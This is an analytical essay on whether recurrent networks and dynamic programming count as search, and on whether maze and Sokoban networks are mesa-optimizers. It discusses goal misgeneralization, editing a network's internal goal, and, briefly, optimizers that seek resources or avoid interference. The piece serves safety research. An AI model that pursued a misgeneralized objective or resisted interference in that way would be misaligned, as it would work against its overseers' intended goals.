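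The same estimate failed to identify correct solutions in N-Queens, a puzzle where the task is to place $N$ queens on an $N \times N$ board so that none attacks another. Salvatori and colleagues trained a network on 10×10 boards and tested it on larger ones. Repeated runs solved almost every board up to 20×20 when a program checked each answer against the rules, but they did no better than a single run when the network's estimate was used to choose the answer.

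Restarts with selection are a search under the broad definition in the first section, because the procedure produces several alternatives and chooses one by a criterion. But researchers wrote the code that generates and compares the runs, while the trained network supplies the candidates and sometimes the score. We can therefore learn little from the success of restarts about whether training produces search on its own.

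Another version of Tiny Recursive Message Passing searches more explicitly. It keeps a list of possible values for each cell, deletes those the network predicts are unlikely, and fixes one undecided cell by sampling from the network's predictions. If it detects a contradiction, it restarts from the original puzzle. Salvatori and colleagues compare this to DPLL, a standard method for logic problems that alternates deduction with trial choices. Here too the designers supplied the loop, and the network learned which values to delete and which to try.

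It is harder to tell whether a single run searches internally. Huang and colleagues show a TRM run in which one Sudoku cell switches between 2 and 6, changes to 3 once, and eventually settles. This looks like trial and error. To count as search, the run would also need an internal measure of how good each attempt is, and that measure would have to affect what happens next. Probes can detect rule violations from HRM's state, but the interventions have not shown that this information affects HRM's later updates.

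### Puzzles unlike those in training

HRM and TRM have not been shown to generalize from easy problems to harder ones. They train on Sudokus of the same difficulty as the test puzzles and on mazes of the same size and path length. Running extra segments increases the number of test puzzles solved, so applying the block beyond its training depth still helps, but this does not show that it would work on a larger grid.

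All the maze results for HRM, TRM and their successors come from mazes no larger than those in training. The closest 2026 result is in *Metriplector* (2026), which describes a different kind of network with 44,000 parameters. It learned from 250 loop-free mazes of 15×15 squares and had F1 scores between 0.95 and 0.99 on mazes of 39×39. F1 combines the share of marked squares that are right with the share of path squares found. A network that missed six squares of a 300-square path and wrongly marked six others would score 0.98, but the exact scoring used for DT-Net would count that maze as a failure.

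Message passing did carry over to larger boards in N-Queens, where the best network solved 63% of 16×16 boards in a single run after training on 10×10. The maze version has no parameters that depend on grid size either, so researchers could run it on 60×60 mazes without retraining. They could also remove the row, column and whole-grid nodes and repeat the test to see whether the local links are enough.

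## Whether dynamic programming counts as search

Value iteration repeats the Bellman update over every state. Given enough sweeps, it finds the shortest route from every square of a maze, with or without loops. It is a useful case for deciding what counts as search because it has no hidden steps, so people can agree on what it does and still disagree about whether it searches. The same question arises for dynamic programming in general, which stores the solutions of subproblems and combines them.

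### Rival definitions

In AI textbooks, a search problem consists of a set of states, an initial state, one or more goals, the actions available in each state, and the result and cost of each action. *Solving Problems by Searching* (2023), a reader's notes on the standard textbook by Russell and Norvig, defines search as simulating sequences of actions in a model until one of them reaches the goal. *Search* (Poole, Mackworth and Menzel, 2013) gives a general procedure. The program keeps a frontier, a collection of paths from the initial state. It repeatedly takes one path from the frontier and extends it by each possible next step, until a path reaches a goal. Search algorithms differ mainly in which path they take next.

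Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, use a broader definition that does not mention a starting state. In their textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, Sutton and Barto define planning as any process that "takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy". A model predicts the next state and reward for each action, and a policy gives an action for each state. Sutton and Barto describe planning over states as mainly a search through those states, and count dynamic programming as one form of it.

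Demski's essay *Selection vs Control*, a reply to Hubinger and colleagues' work on mesa-optimizers, divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process builds a candidate, gets feedback on its quality, tries again, and then outputs one choice. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, acts in the world and can follow only one path. Demski reads Hubinger and colleagues' definition as covering selection but not control, and questions that choice because a powerful controller could be dangerous without any internal search. Demski also has doubts about the distinction, which may separate two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

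The definition Taufeeque and colleagues applied to their Sokoban network is stricter because it requires comparing the predicted outcomes of several plans.

Value iteration clearly meets Sutton and Barto's definition. It does not fit the frontier procedure, because it keeps no paths and has no starting point. Whether it counts as selection, or meets the Sokoban definition, depends on whether comparing actions at single squares amounts to comparing plans.

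### Why k sweeps cover every k-step plan

The argument that dynamic programming counts as search has three premises. The first is that every update compares alternatives. At each square, the update computes a value for every action and keeps the largest.

The second is a theorem about what the numbers mean. Suppose each action has only one possible result, and all values start at zero. Let a plan be a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$ that takes the agent from $s_1 = s$ through the states $s_2, s_3$ and so on. After $k$ sweeps, the value of $s$ is the best return of any $k$-step plan:

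$$V_k(s) = \max_{a_1, \dots, a_k} \left[ R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma R(s_2,a_2) + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R(s_k,a_k) \right].$$

The proof is by induction. For $k = 0$, the only plan is to do nothing, and its return is zero, which is the starting value. Now assume the claim holds for $k-1$ sweeps. The first reward does not depend on any later action, so we can choose the later actions first and leave that reward outside the maximum:

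$$V_k(s) = \max_{a_1} \left[ R(s,a_1) + \gamma \max_{a_2, \dots, a_k} \left( R(s_2,a_2) + \dots + \gamma^{k-2} R(s_k,a_k) \right) \right].$$

By assumption, the inner maximum is $V_{k-1}(s_2)$, and substituting it gives the Bellman update. LaValle's *Backward value iteration*, from a planning textbook, has the same derivation with costs and a minimum.

This is why the value of A in the earlier corridor A–B–C–G stayed at 0 until the third sweep. Any plan that gets from A to G takes at least three steps.

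The iterations also cover shorter plans. In *Optimal Plans of Unspecified Lengths*, LaValle adds an action that ends the plan, after which nothing changes and no cost accumulates. A two-step plan then counts as a five-step plan that ends early. In the maze, ending the walk at the goal has the same effect. LaValle therefore describes 25 iterations as considering "all plans of length 25 or less".

The argument still largely holds under two changes to its assumptions. If the values don't start at zero, each plan's return also includes $\gamma^k$ times the starting value of the state where the plan ends. The sweeps then resemble a chess program that looks $k$ moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. If actions have uncertain results, the sweeps find the best $k$-step policy instead of the best fixed sequence of actions, and the policy can choose later actions based on what has happened.

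The third premise is that a procedure chooses among a set of plans if it always finds the best one by comparing alternatives. It doesn't have to list every plan to do this. LaValle (2020), in *Optimal Fixed-Length Plans*, calls listing every sequence "clearly prohibitive" because the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. The table compares listing every sequence with dynamic programming for a grid of 100 squares with four actions each.

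| Plan length | Sequences from one start | Action values computed by the sweeps, for all starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps | 1,048,576 | 4,000 |
| 20 steps | about 1.1 trillion | 8,000 |

The sweeps save computation because many plans pass through the same square. There are 1,024 ways to make the first five moves of a ten-step plan, but they can end on at most 61 different squares. From each of those squares, there are another 1,024 ways to continue. Once the sweeps have found the best continuation from a square, it applies to every plan that arrives there with five moves left, so each comparison rules out many plans at once.

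### Search algorithms that use the same update

Textbooks often group dynamic programming with search. Poole and Mackworth cover it under *Search Refinements* and build the table of distances by searching backwards from the goal. Stanford's AI course CS221 lists it among the algorithms for search problems. Sutton's *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming* presents it as a way to reach optimal actions "no matter how extensive a search is required". This is only weak evidence that dynamic programming counts as search, since a chapter or course may group methods by the problems they solve rather than by how they work.

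Mathematical results connecting specific algorithms are more persuasive. Barto, Bradtke and Singh introduced real-time dynamic programming in *Learning to act using real-time dynamic programming* (1995). An agent starts in an initial state, applies the Bellman update to its current state, takes the action that looks best, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. It then returns to the start and tries again with the improved values. The method generalizes an established search algorithm, Learning Real-Time A*, to actions with uncertain results. Helmert and Röger explain in their lecture slides that real-time dynamic programming stores values only for relevant states, whereas value iteration has to update every state repeatedly.

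Bonet and Geffner (2006), in *Learning Depth-First Search*, describe a general scheme that covers many algorithms of this kind:

1. Give every state an estimated cost that is never too high.
2. From the start, follow the actions that look best until you find a state whose estimate disagrees with its Bellman update.
3. Update that state and return to step 2. Stop when no such state is left.

They prove that the resulting plan is optimal even if estimates elsewhere are still wrong. When each action has only one possible result, their algorithm, LDFS, follows the same paths and stores the same values as IDA* with transposition tables. IDA* is a standard search algorithm that explores paths up to a cost limit and then raises the limit, and the tables store its updated estimates for each state.

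Bonet and Geffner compared the number of updates on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3×3 frame. The instance they used takes 20 moves to solve.

| Version | Value iteration | LDFS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every move works | 3,991,680 updates | 590 updates |
| Each move works 90% of the time | 6,168,960 updates | 117,204 updates |

The first figure equals 22 sweeps over the 181,440 positions a player can reach. LDFS needed far fewer updates because it used the start position and the estimates to choose which positions to update. Both methods apply the same kind of update, so the update alone cannot be what makes only one of them a search method.

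### Objections and replies

One objection is that value iteration never represents a whole plan. After three sweeps, square A in the corridor holds the number 0.81, not the sequence "right, right, right". The route appears only afterwards, when the agent takes the best step from each square. If selection means building candidates and scoring them, value iteration seems to have no candidates longer than one action.

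The reply is that each number is the exact score of a plan, which consists of one action followed by the best continuation. Storing the winning action along with its value would record the plans themselves. Ten sweeps over 100 squares would store 1,000 actions, enough to read off the best plan of any length up to ten from any square. Keeping these records would not change any of the comparisons, so it would be odd if it turned the procedure into search. Demski also counts game-tree search in chess programs as selection, although such programs evaluate a move recursively, by looking for good moves in the smaller games that follow it. Value iteration uses the same kind of recursion.

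This reply does not fully answer the objection under the Sokoban definition, which requires several plans. Value iteration scores several plans at each square but keeps only the best score. A reader who thinks rival plans must coexist for some time can reasonably say that value iteration does not meet the definition.

A second objection is that a search uses what it has found so far to decide where to look next, while this procedure is not directed at anything in particular. LaValle notes that backward value iteration never uses the initial state. It applies the same update at every square, in an order fixed in advance, including squares that no sensible route from the start would cross.

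But listing all 1,048,576 sequences also follows a fixed order, and it is hard to deny that this is a search, though a wasteful one. Demski says that a powerful search is usually good at choosing what to evaluate next, but allows for the extreme case in which evaluation takes so little compute that a program can check every option. Value iteration solves the problem for all starts at once, so there is no reason for it to favour one of them. The objection identifies a real difference, as the 8-puzzle results show, but the difference is between directed and undirected search.

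The third objection is that some physical systems find shortest routes, but few people would describe them as searching. Suppose someone lays a fuse along every corridor of a maze and lights it at the goal. If the fuse burns at a constant speed, the flame first reaches each square by the shortest route, and the arrival times satisfy the same recurrence as the distances in Bellman–Ford. Similarly, if we make a net whose knots are towns and whose strings are proportional in length to the roads between them, then pull two knots apart, the first strings to go taut mark the shortest route.

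This objection defeats any argument that relies on the theorem alone, because a process can settle into the best plan, and even satisfy the Bellman equation, without searching. The case for value iteration therefore also needs the first premise, that the procedure works out a score for each alternative and compares them. When a second flame reaches a junction, it goes out because the fuse there has already burnt, and nothing records how much later it arrived. The Bellman update, by contrast, computes a number for every action, including the losing ones. Some cases are hard to classify with this distinction. An engineer could build a circuit that finds a minimum by letting electrical signals race, and it is unclear whether that circuit compares anything.

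### Four test cases

The definitions can be tested on other procedures that solve mazes. The table applies three of the criteria that have come up so far.

| Procedure | Extends paths from a start | Compares scores | Works out an answer for each new problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value iteration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Breadth-first search | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
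| Stored table of moves | No | No | No |
| Dead-end filling | No | No | Yes |

Moore invented breadth-first search in 1959, according to the textbook *foundations of computational agents*. Although the method has "search" in its name, it never has to compare two route lengths, because when all steps are the same length, no later route to a square can be shorter than the first. It can also run backwards, and in *Wavefront propagation algorithms* LaValle describes a wave of this kind that starts at the goal.

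Value iteration on a maze produces the same wave, since a square $d$ steps from the goal gets its value in sweep $d$. The only difference between the two procedures is that breadth-first search keeps a list of the squares at the edge of the wave, while value iteration revisits every square. Anyone who counts the wave as search but not value iteration would have to say that the list makes the difference.

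The marking rule from the first section, which switches on every square reachable from the start, is a breadth-first search that does not record distances. It would count as graph search in the textbook sense, but not as search under Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

LaValle calls Dijkstra's algorithm both a "systematic search algorithm" and a "special form of dynamic programming" (*Dijkstra's algorithm*). It keeps a queue of states sorted by their best known distance from the start, repeatedly removes the nearest one, and checks whether going through it shortens the route to any neighbour. In *Dijkstra Revisited*, LaValle explains that the algorithm is very much like value iteration, except that it keeps track of where values can still change.

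In the five-node graph used earlier for Bellman–Ford, Dijkstra's algorithm settles the nodes in the order S, B, A, C, D. It adds an edge's weight to a distance at most 12 times, twice for each of the six edges. Bellman–Ford makes the same 12 additions in every round, or 48 in four rounds, and ends with the same distances. Any definition of search that includes Dijkstra's algorithm but excludes Bellman–Ford has to depend on the order of the work.

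Once value iteration has finished, a programmer can save a table of the best move for each square and delete everything else. An agent using the table makes the same moves as before without comparing any moves. Amortised optimization fits this case. Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* contrasts direct optimizers, which compute the best response when a problem arrives, with amortised ones, which evaluate a function fixed in advance, and treats the two as ends of a spectrum.

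A programmer could also save the distances in a table and leave the last step to the agent. In an example from *Search Refinements*, an agent at one node compares three totals, $2 + 12$, $11 + 3$ and $4 + 7$, and takes the third route because its total is lowest. Poole and Mackworth's *Dynamic Programming*, from an earlier edition, describes such a table as a perfect heuristic, or estimate of the remaining cost, for the search algorithm A*. With it, A* needs to keep only one path in its frontier. The agent still searches, but only one step ahead, because the program that built the table has already done the rest.

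A table of moves is practical only when there are few problems, because it needs separate entries for each maze layout and goal. Perfect 9×9 mazes made on a five-by-five lattice have 557,568,000 possible layouts, even before choosing a start and a goal.

Dead-end filling fits Sutton and Barto's definition of planning because it takes a maze and produces a route. But they also claim that all planning methods of this kind compute values as a key step, and dead-end filling computes none. Either their claim is too broad or dead-end filling isn't planning in the sense they intended.

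Filling does remove alternatives. Demski's simplest example of selection is a filter, which accepts some elements and rejects others, and each round of filling is a filter on squares. The filter tests whether a square has one open neighbour, not how good any route is.

The earlier formula for the round in which the rule fills a side-branch square takes a maximum over neighbours, much like a Bellman update. It gives the length of the longest walk from the square to a dead end, counting both ends. But the rule does not search for long dead ends. It fills each square once only one neighbour is open, so the maximum appears in the timing and not in the stored state. As with the burning fuse, a recurrence can correctly describe a process that makes no comparisons.

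These cases favour calling value iteration a search, in the sense of choosing among scored alternatives. Its reward map defines an objective, and every update uses that objective to compare actions. This is also the relevant sense for mesa-optimizers, because the concern is that a trained system may choose actions well according to the wrong objective. A definition based on a start and a frontier would exclude value iteration, even though it ranks every action by reward, and would include a flood fill that has no objective.

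### Words and behaviour

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Two people who disagree about whether Bellman–Ford is a search will still predict the same distance at every node after every round. Their predictions will also match for value iteration if they know that is the procedure. When the procedure is unknown, each of the criteria above leads to a test.

A procedure that compares scores should respond when a penalty is added to one route. In the small looped maze with a passage of three squares between e and f, suppose the discount is 0.9 and the reward at the goal is 1. Going straight from b to c is then worth 0.9, and the detour through the passage is worth $0.9^7$, or about 0.48. A penalty of 0.5 on the step from b to c reduces the value of the direct route to 0.4, so value iteration switches to the detour. Dead-end filling gives the same output as before, because the penalty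 doesn't change how many open neighbours any square has.

Backward value iteration doesn't use the start, so moving the start leaves the values unchanged and affects only the route that the agent reads off. A directed search would examine different states, and would usually finish sooner if the new start were close to the goal. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two by moving the start and recording which parts of the network's state change, without deciding which procedure counts as search.

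One test is to move the goal or close a corridor. A stored table keeps giving the old moves, while a procedure that works out its answer for each problem adjusts. The change must be one that the table's entries do not already cover, since a large enough table could include a few alternative goals.

The proof that $k$ sweeps find the best $k$-step plan assumes that each reward depends only on the current state and action. This assumption fails if a square contains a coin that the agent can collect only once, but the state records only the agent's position. Value iteration then counts the coin again on every visit and may send the agent back and forth across it. A program that lists complete plans and scores each one as a whole would count the coin once.

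Dynamic programming can handle the coin if the state also records whether the agent has taken it, but each coin then doubles the number of states. Four coins on a grid of 100 squares give 1,600 states, and ten give 102,400. In such problems, a network that stored only one value per square would make errors that a program scoring whole plans would not.

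## How the networks compare: search, goals and generality

When Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced the easy-to-hard test, they compared it to how a person learns to solve small mazes and then extends the same "search techniques" to larger ones. Some networks have since passed the test without searching in any ordinary sense. The table compares the findings for each kind of network.

| Network | What each position stores | What the repeated rule does | Are alternatives represented? | Are they scored? | How it fails |
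| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix sums | A running parity | Passes the parity along and corrects it | No | No | Early versions lose finished answers |
| DT-Net | Roughly, whether the square can still be on the path | Removes dead ends and restores squares wrongly removed | Only as squares not yet removed | No sign of it | Keeps loops, makes errors at open starts |
| Chess | Unknown | Unknown | Several likely squares appear in the output | Only as confidence in each square | Gains little from extra iterations |
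| Value iteration networks | A number meant as a value | Takes the best action value | Yes, as actions | Yes, by design | Long routes, unless training is specially adapted |
| Message passing for shortest paths | A distance or a learned equivalent | Combines messages from neighbours | Yes, as routes through each neighbour | Yes, by length | Errors grow far from the source |
| Sokoban | The strength of each future push or move | Extends, prunes and selects paths | Yes, as partial routes | Partly, by strength | Paths fade on large boards, boxes conflict |
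| HRM and TRM | Part of a draft answer and of a working state | Revises the draft using the whole grid | One after another, in some runs | Errors are readable, but with no sign of use | Settle on wrong answers |

Scores are easiest to find in networks whose designers built them in. A value iteration network compares scores by taking a maximum because its architecture includes that step, so we learn little from it about what training produces. The Sokoban network is the clearest case in which training produced a comparison that nobody had built in or demonstrated to the network.

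### Four tests of goal-directedness

Researchers can test whether a network is steering towards a goal by changing the goal in the input, changing it in the network's internal state, changing which moves are possible, or allowing more iterations. These tests are more informative than a correct answer, which does not show this. A system that searches for a route should adjust to the first three changes and do better on long problems when given more iterations. The table leaves out prefix sums because they have no goal or moves. A dash marks a test that none of the studies reports.

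| Network | Goal changed in the input | Goal changed in the state | Moves changed | More iterations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DT-Net | Corrects its answer when the goal moves closer | Recovers from another maze's state | Fails on new mazes with loops | Solves larger perfect mazes, but not loops |
| Chess | – | – | – | Small gains |
| Value iteration networks | Only in new maps | – | Only in new maps | Needed for longer routes |
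| Message passing | Only in new graphs | – | Only in new graphs | Helps some designs, harms others |
| Sokoban | Plans for extra boxes and targets | Weak effect | Avoids new walls, but uses only some new openings | Solves more levels |
| HRM and TRM | Only in new puzzles | Whole states swapped between puzzles | Only in new puzzles | Solves more puzzles |

The Sokoban results are the most detailed. Bush and colleagues trained their agent only on levels with four boxes and four targets, but it still formed routes between them on levels with five or six of each. When they gave the network levels with no agent on the board, it also formed routes from boxes to targets, though in some levels the plan later disappeared for reasons they could not explain. They take this as evidence that the network searches for ways to connect boxes with targets. However, no plan can have any effect without an agent,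 so a network that chose plans by their consequences would have no basis for choosing one. The result therefore fits equally well with path-building that starts whenever boxes and targets are present.

Changing the goal inside the network has proved much harder than changing the plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to read which target the agent would fill next, then edited the network's state to represent a different one. Even by their most generous measure, the edit redirected the agent only 13% of the time, far less often than edits to the direction of a push. The network may not store its choice of target separately, since the choice could follow from which paths connect. But the target probe was much less accurate than the push probe, so the edit may have missed the relevant part of the state.

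DT-Net poses a different problem for this test because it reads the goal again at every iteration, so researchers would probably have to repeat an edit to any internal copy of the goal each time. Rereading the goal also helps to explain why DT-Net recovered when Bansal and colleagues swapped in another maze's state. The post *understanding mesa optimization using toy models* suggests looking for an explicit internal target in transformers that solve mazes, building on earlier work on retargeting, which redirects an agent by editing its internal goal.

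Bush and colleagues also added walls during play to block routes the agent had already planned. In all five examples, it formed a new route. When they removed walls to open shorter routes, the agent missed some of them. They suspect this is because it treats some routes as complete and stops improving them. Exact value iteration would switch to the shorter route after enough sweeps, whereas the Sokoban network seems to search for a route that works and only sometimes for a better one.

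The network also resists some bad plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their edits tended to fail when the new push would leave a box stuck against a wall. When they stopped editing, the network usually replaced the imposed plan with a better one. We would expect this from a system that steers towards solving the level. But the edits changed only one square, and Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the rest of the state still contained information that contradicted the edits.

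Adding iterations is the easiest change to make, but a resulting improvement is weak evidence of search, because extra layers can also help a network that is only recognizing more complicated patterns. The Sokoban evidence is somewhat stronger because Bush and colleagues tracked their agent during training. The agent began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once its future pushes and moves had become easy to read from its state, which suggests that it uses the extra iterations to work on its plan.

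### Are any of them mesa-optimizers?

Hubinger and colleagues write in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that every AI system is optimized for something, but that the system may not itself optimize for anything. To decide whether it does, they look for an internal search and an explicit objective.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who did the FAR AI analysis of the maze network, uses a looser standard. Garriga-Alonso considers the network technically a learned optimizer because it can connect any two squares, but thinks its range of goals is too narrow to make it very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. However, the hand-written marking rule also works for any two squares without comparing anything, so accepting many goals is different from searching for ways to reach them. Whoever draws the maze supplies DT-Net's goal, which makes the goal more like an argument passed to a function.

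Taufeeque and colleagues make a much stronger claim about the Sokoban network. Their 2025 paper cites it to answer "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Others had already proposed transformers that fit a linear regression to examples in their input as mesa-optimizers, but Taufeeque and colleagues do not count this behaviour as agentic.

They list four components of a search algorithm and argue that parts of the network correspond to them:

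1. A representation of states. The path channels hold future moves at each square.
2. A transition model, which predicts where an action leads. The extension weights shift a path to the square that a push would reach, and negative values block moves into walls.
3. A heuristic for what to explore next. Paths continue straight more readily than they turn.
4. A value function for choosing a plan. Paths compete, and the stronger one wins.

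As with bidirectional search, the match is better for a single box than for the whole puzzle. The value function also has biases unrelated to the reward. In one level with two equally good routes, the network went down first because its "down" channels reinforce themselves more strongly than its "right" channels.

Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer therefore depends on what counts as an objective. The network compares competing routes, and the comparison affects what the agent does. Calling it a mesa-optimizer is reasonable if path strength counts as a score, but the evidence is incomplete if the objective must rate the predicted outcomes of plans.

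Even if these networks count as optimizers, not all the usual worries about optimizers apply. An optimizer whose objective concerns consequences in the world may benefit from gaining resources or avoiding interference. DT-Net only labels a picture. The Sokoban agent does act, and its pacing loses points but gives it useful extra time to compute. But training directly rewarded the results of pacing, and nobody has shown that the network infers that more time would help.

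### A wrong goal or a failed method

Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may explain DT-Net's failures on loops. The term usually describes a system that remains competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal, like the agent that heads for red objects instead of doors.

For DT-Net, the wrong goal could be to keep every square that is not part of a dead end. On perfect mazes, this gives exactly the path. On looped mazes, DT-Net closely agrees with dead-end filling, which suggests that it is competent at this goal there too.

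Alternatively, the goal may still be to find the route, but the method cannot handle loops. This predicts the same outputs as a wrong goal would, because both explanations describe the same rule. Dead-end filling does not store an objective separately, so there is no objective that could be right while the rest of the procedure is wrong. If DT-Net doesn't store one either, then whether its failure on loops comes from a wrong goal or a wrong method is largely a matter of description.

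Perfect mazes with open starts provide a better test because, in these mazes, finding the route and removing every dead end lead to the same answer. DT-Net often gives a different answer, and in those cases its method has failed under either goal. Inventing a third goal to fit each mistake would explain nothing.

The task is ambiguous on mazes with loops, which also affects what counts as a wrong goal. Knutson and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is a valid path of minimal length. In one of their examples, the simpler network IT-Net draws a valid path of length 11 where the shortest has length 8, which is wrong by this standard but would be right if any valid path counted. DT-Net's answers with loops left in are wrong by either standard because they are not a single path.

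One way to tell whether a network fails because of a wrong goal or a wrong method is to improve the method without adding information about the goal. The Sokoban network failed on large boards until Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the weights that extend paths, which added no information about where boxes belong. Thinking steps add no such information either. In both cases, the network evidently already had the right goal. Bush and colleagues also steered their agent towards optimal play in levels it could not normally solve, but this is weaker evidence because their edits supplied part of the plan.

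No comparable repair is known for DT-Net's trouble with loops. A useful experiment would let DT-Net solve a perfect maze, then open a wall to create a longer alternative route and keep the network running. Its state would already contain the correct shortest path when the wall opened. If the network kept that path, its trouble with loops would lie in reaching the right answer. If it added the loop, it would be replacing a right answer with a wrong one, which would favour the wrong-goal description. The result is hard to predict because DT-Net can reopen squares, whereas textbook dead-end filling never does and so would keep the path.

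Similarly, the Sokoban network may have a slightly wrong objective or an efficient method for pursuing the right one. Taufeeque and colleagues say its value function differs from the training reward in "benign ways", since it ignores path length but timing usually favours shorter paths anyway. The two possibilities would produce different behaviour only when researchers give one path an artificial head start.

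### From small networks to large ones

The essay *clarifying mesa optimization*, written for a research programme's winter 2022 round, argues that the standard definition of mesa-optimization is hard to apply. Read literally, the definition might include sparse linear regression, or an attention layer that scans its inputs and reweights them. According to the essay, large models will probably use a mixture of heuristics instead of a clean search. They would resemble a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who does little searching in that second but relies on judgement shaped by years of explicit search.

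The essay therefore suggests that we may not learn much about search in a large network by studying it in a toy one. It compares the attempt to studying how babies move their hands to understand how adults would plan to take over the world. Part of the argument is that a feed-forward network cannot reuse a module, so it would have to store a copy of a repeated procedure in several layers. The essay says that its arguments would need rethinking if networks became more recurrent.

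Weight-tied networks have this kind of recurrence, and some of them learn a simple step they can repeat many times. But the essay's description also fits some of the results. The Sokoban network combines a repeated rule with a preference for straight lines, arbitrary tie-breaking and unexplained switches between boxes. The essay predicts that networks trained on small optimization problems will not rediscover dynamic programming, but a commenter disagrees for networks with enough layers. The results on graph algorithms partly support both views.

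The Sokoban network is good evidence that a network can learn a planning procedure from ordinary reward training, without being explicitly trained to plan. Its competition between paths appeared after about 19 million of two billion training moves. But success in one game does not show that training would produce a search that works across many kinds of problem. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with a different architecture and preliminary signs in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

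Taufeeque and colleagues hope eventually to detect mesa-optimizers automatically and change their goals. Their Sokoban methods may not transfer easily to language models, partly because the Sokoban network is so small. Their slides note that it is about a hundredth the size of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The network also has a separate set of numbers for every square of the board, so researchers knew where to look for a plan. A language model has no such layout for most of the problems it solves, and it may do much of its planning in the text it writes between passes through its network.
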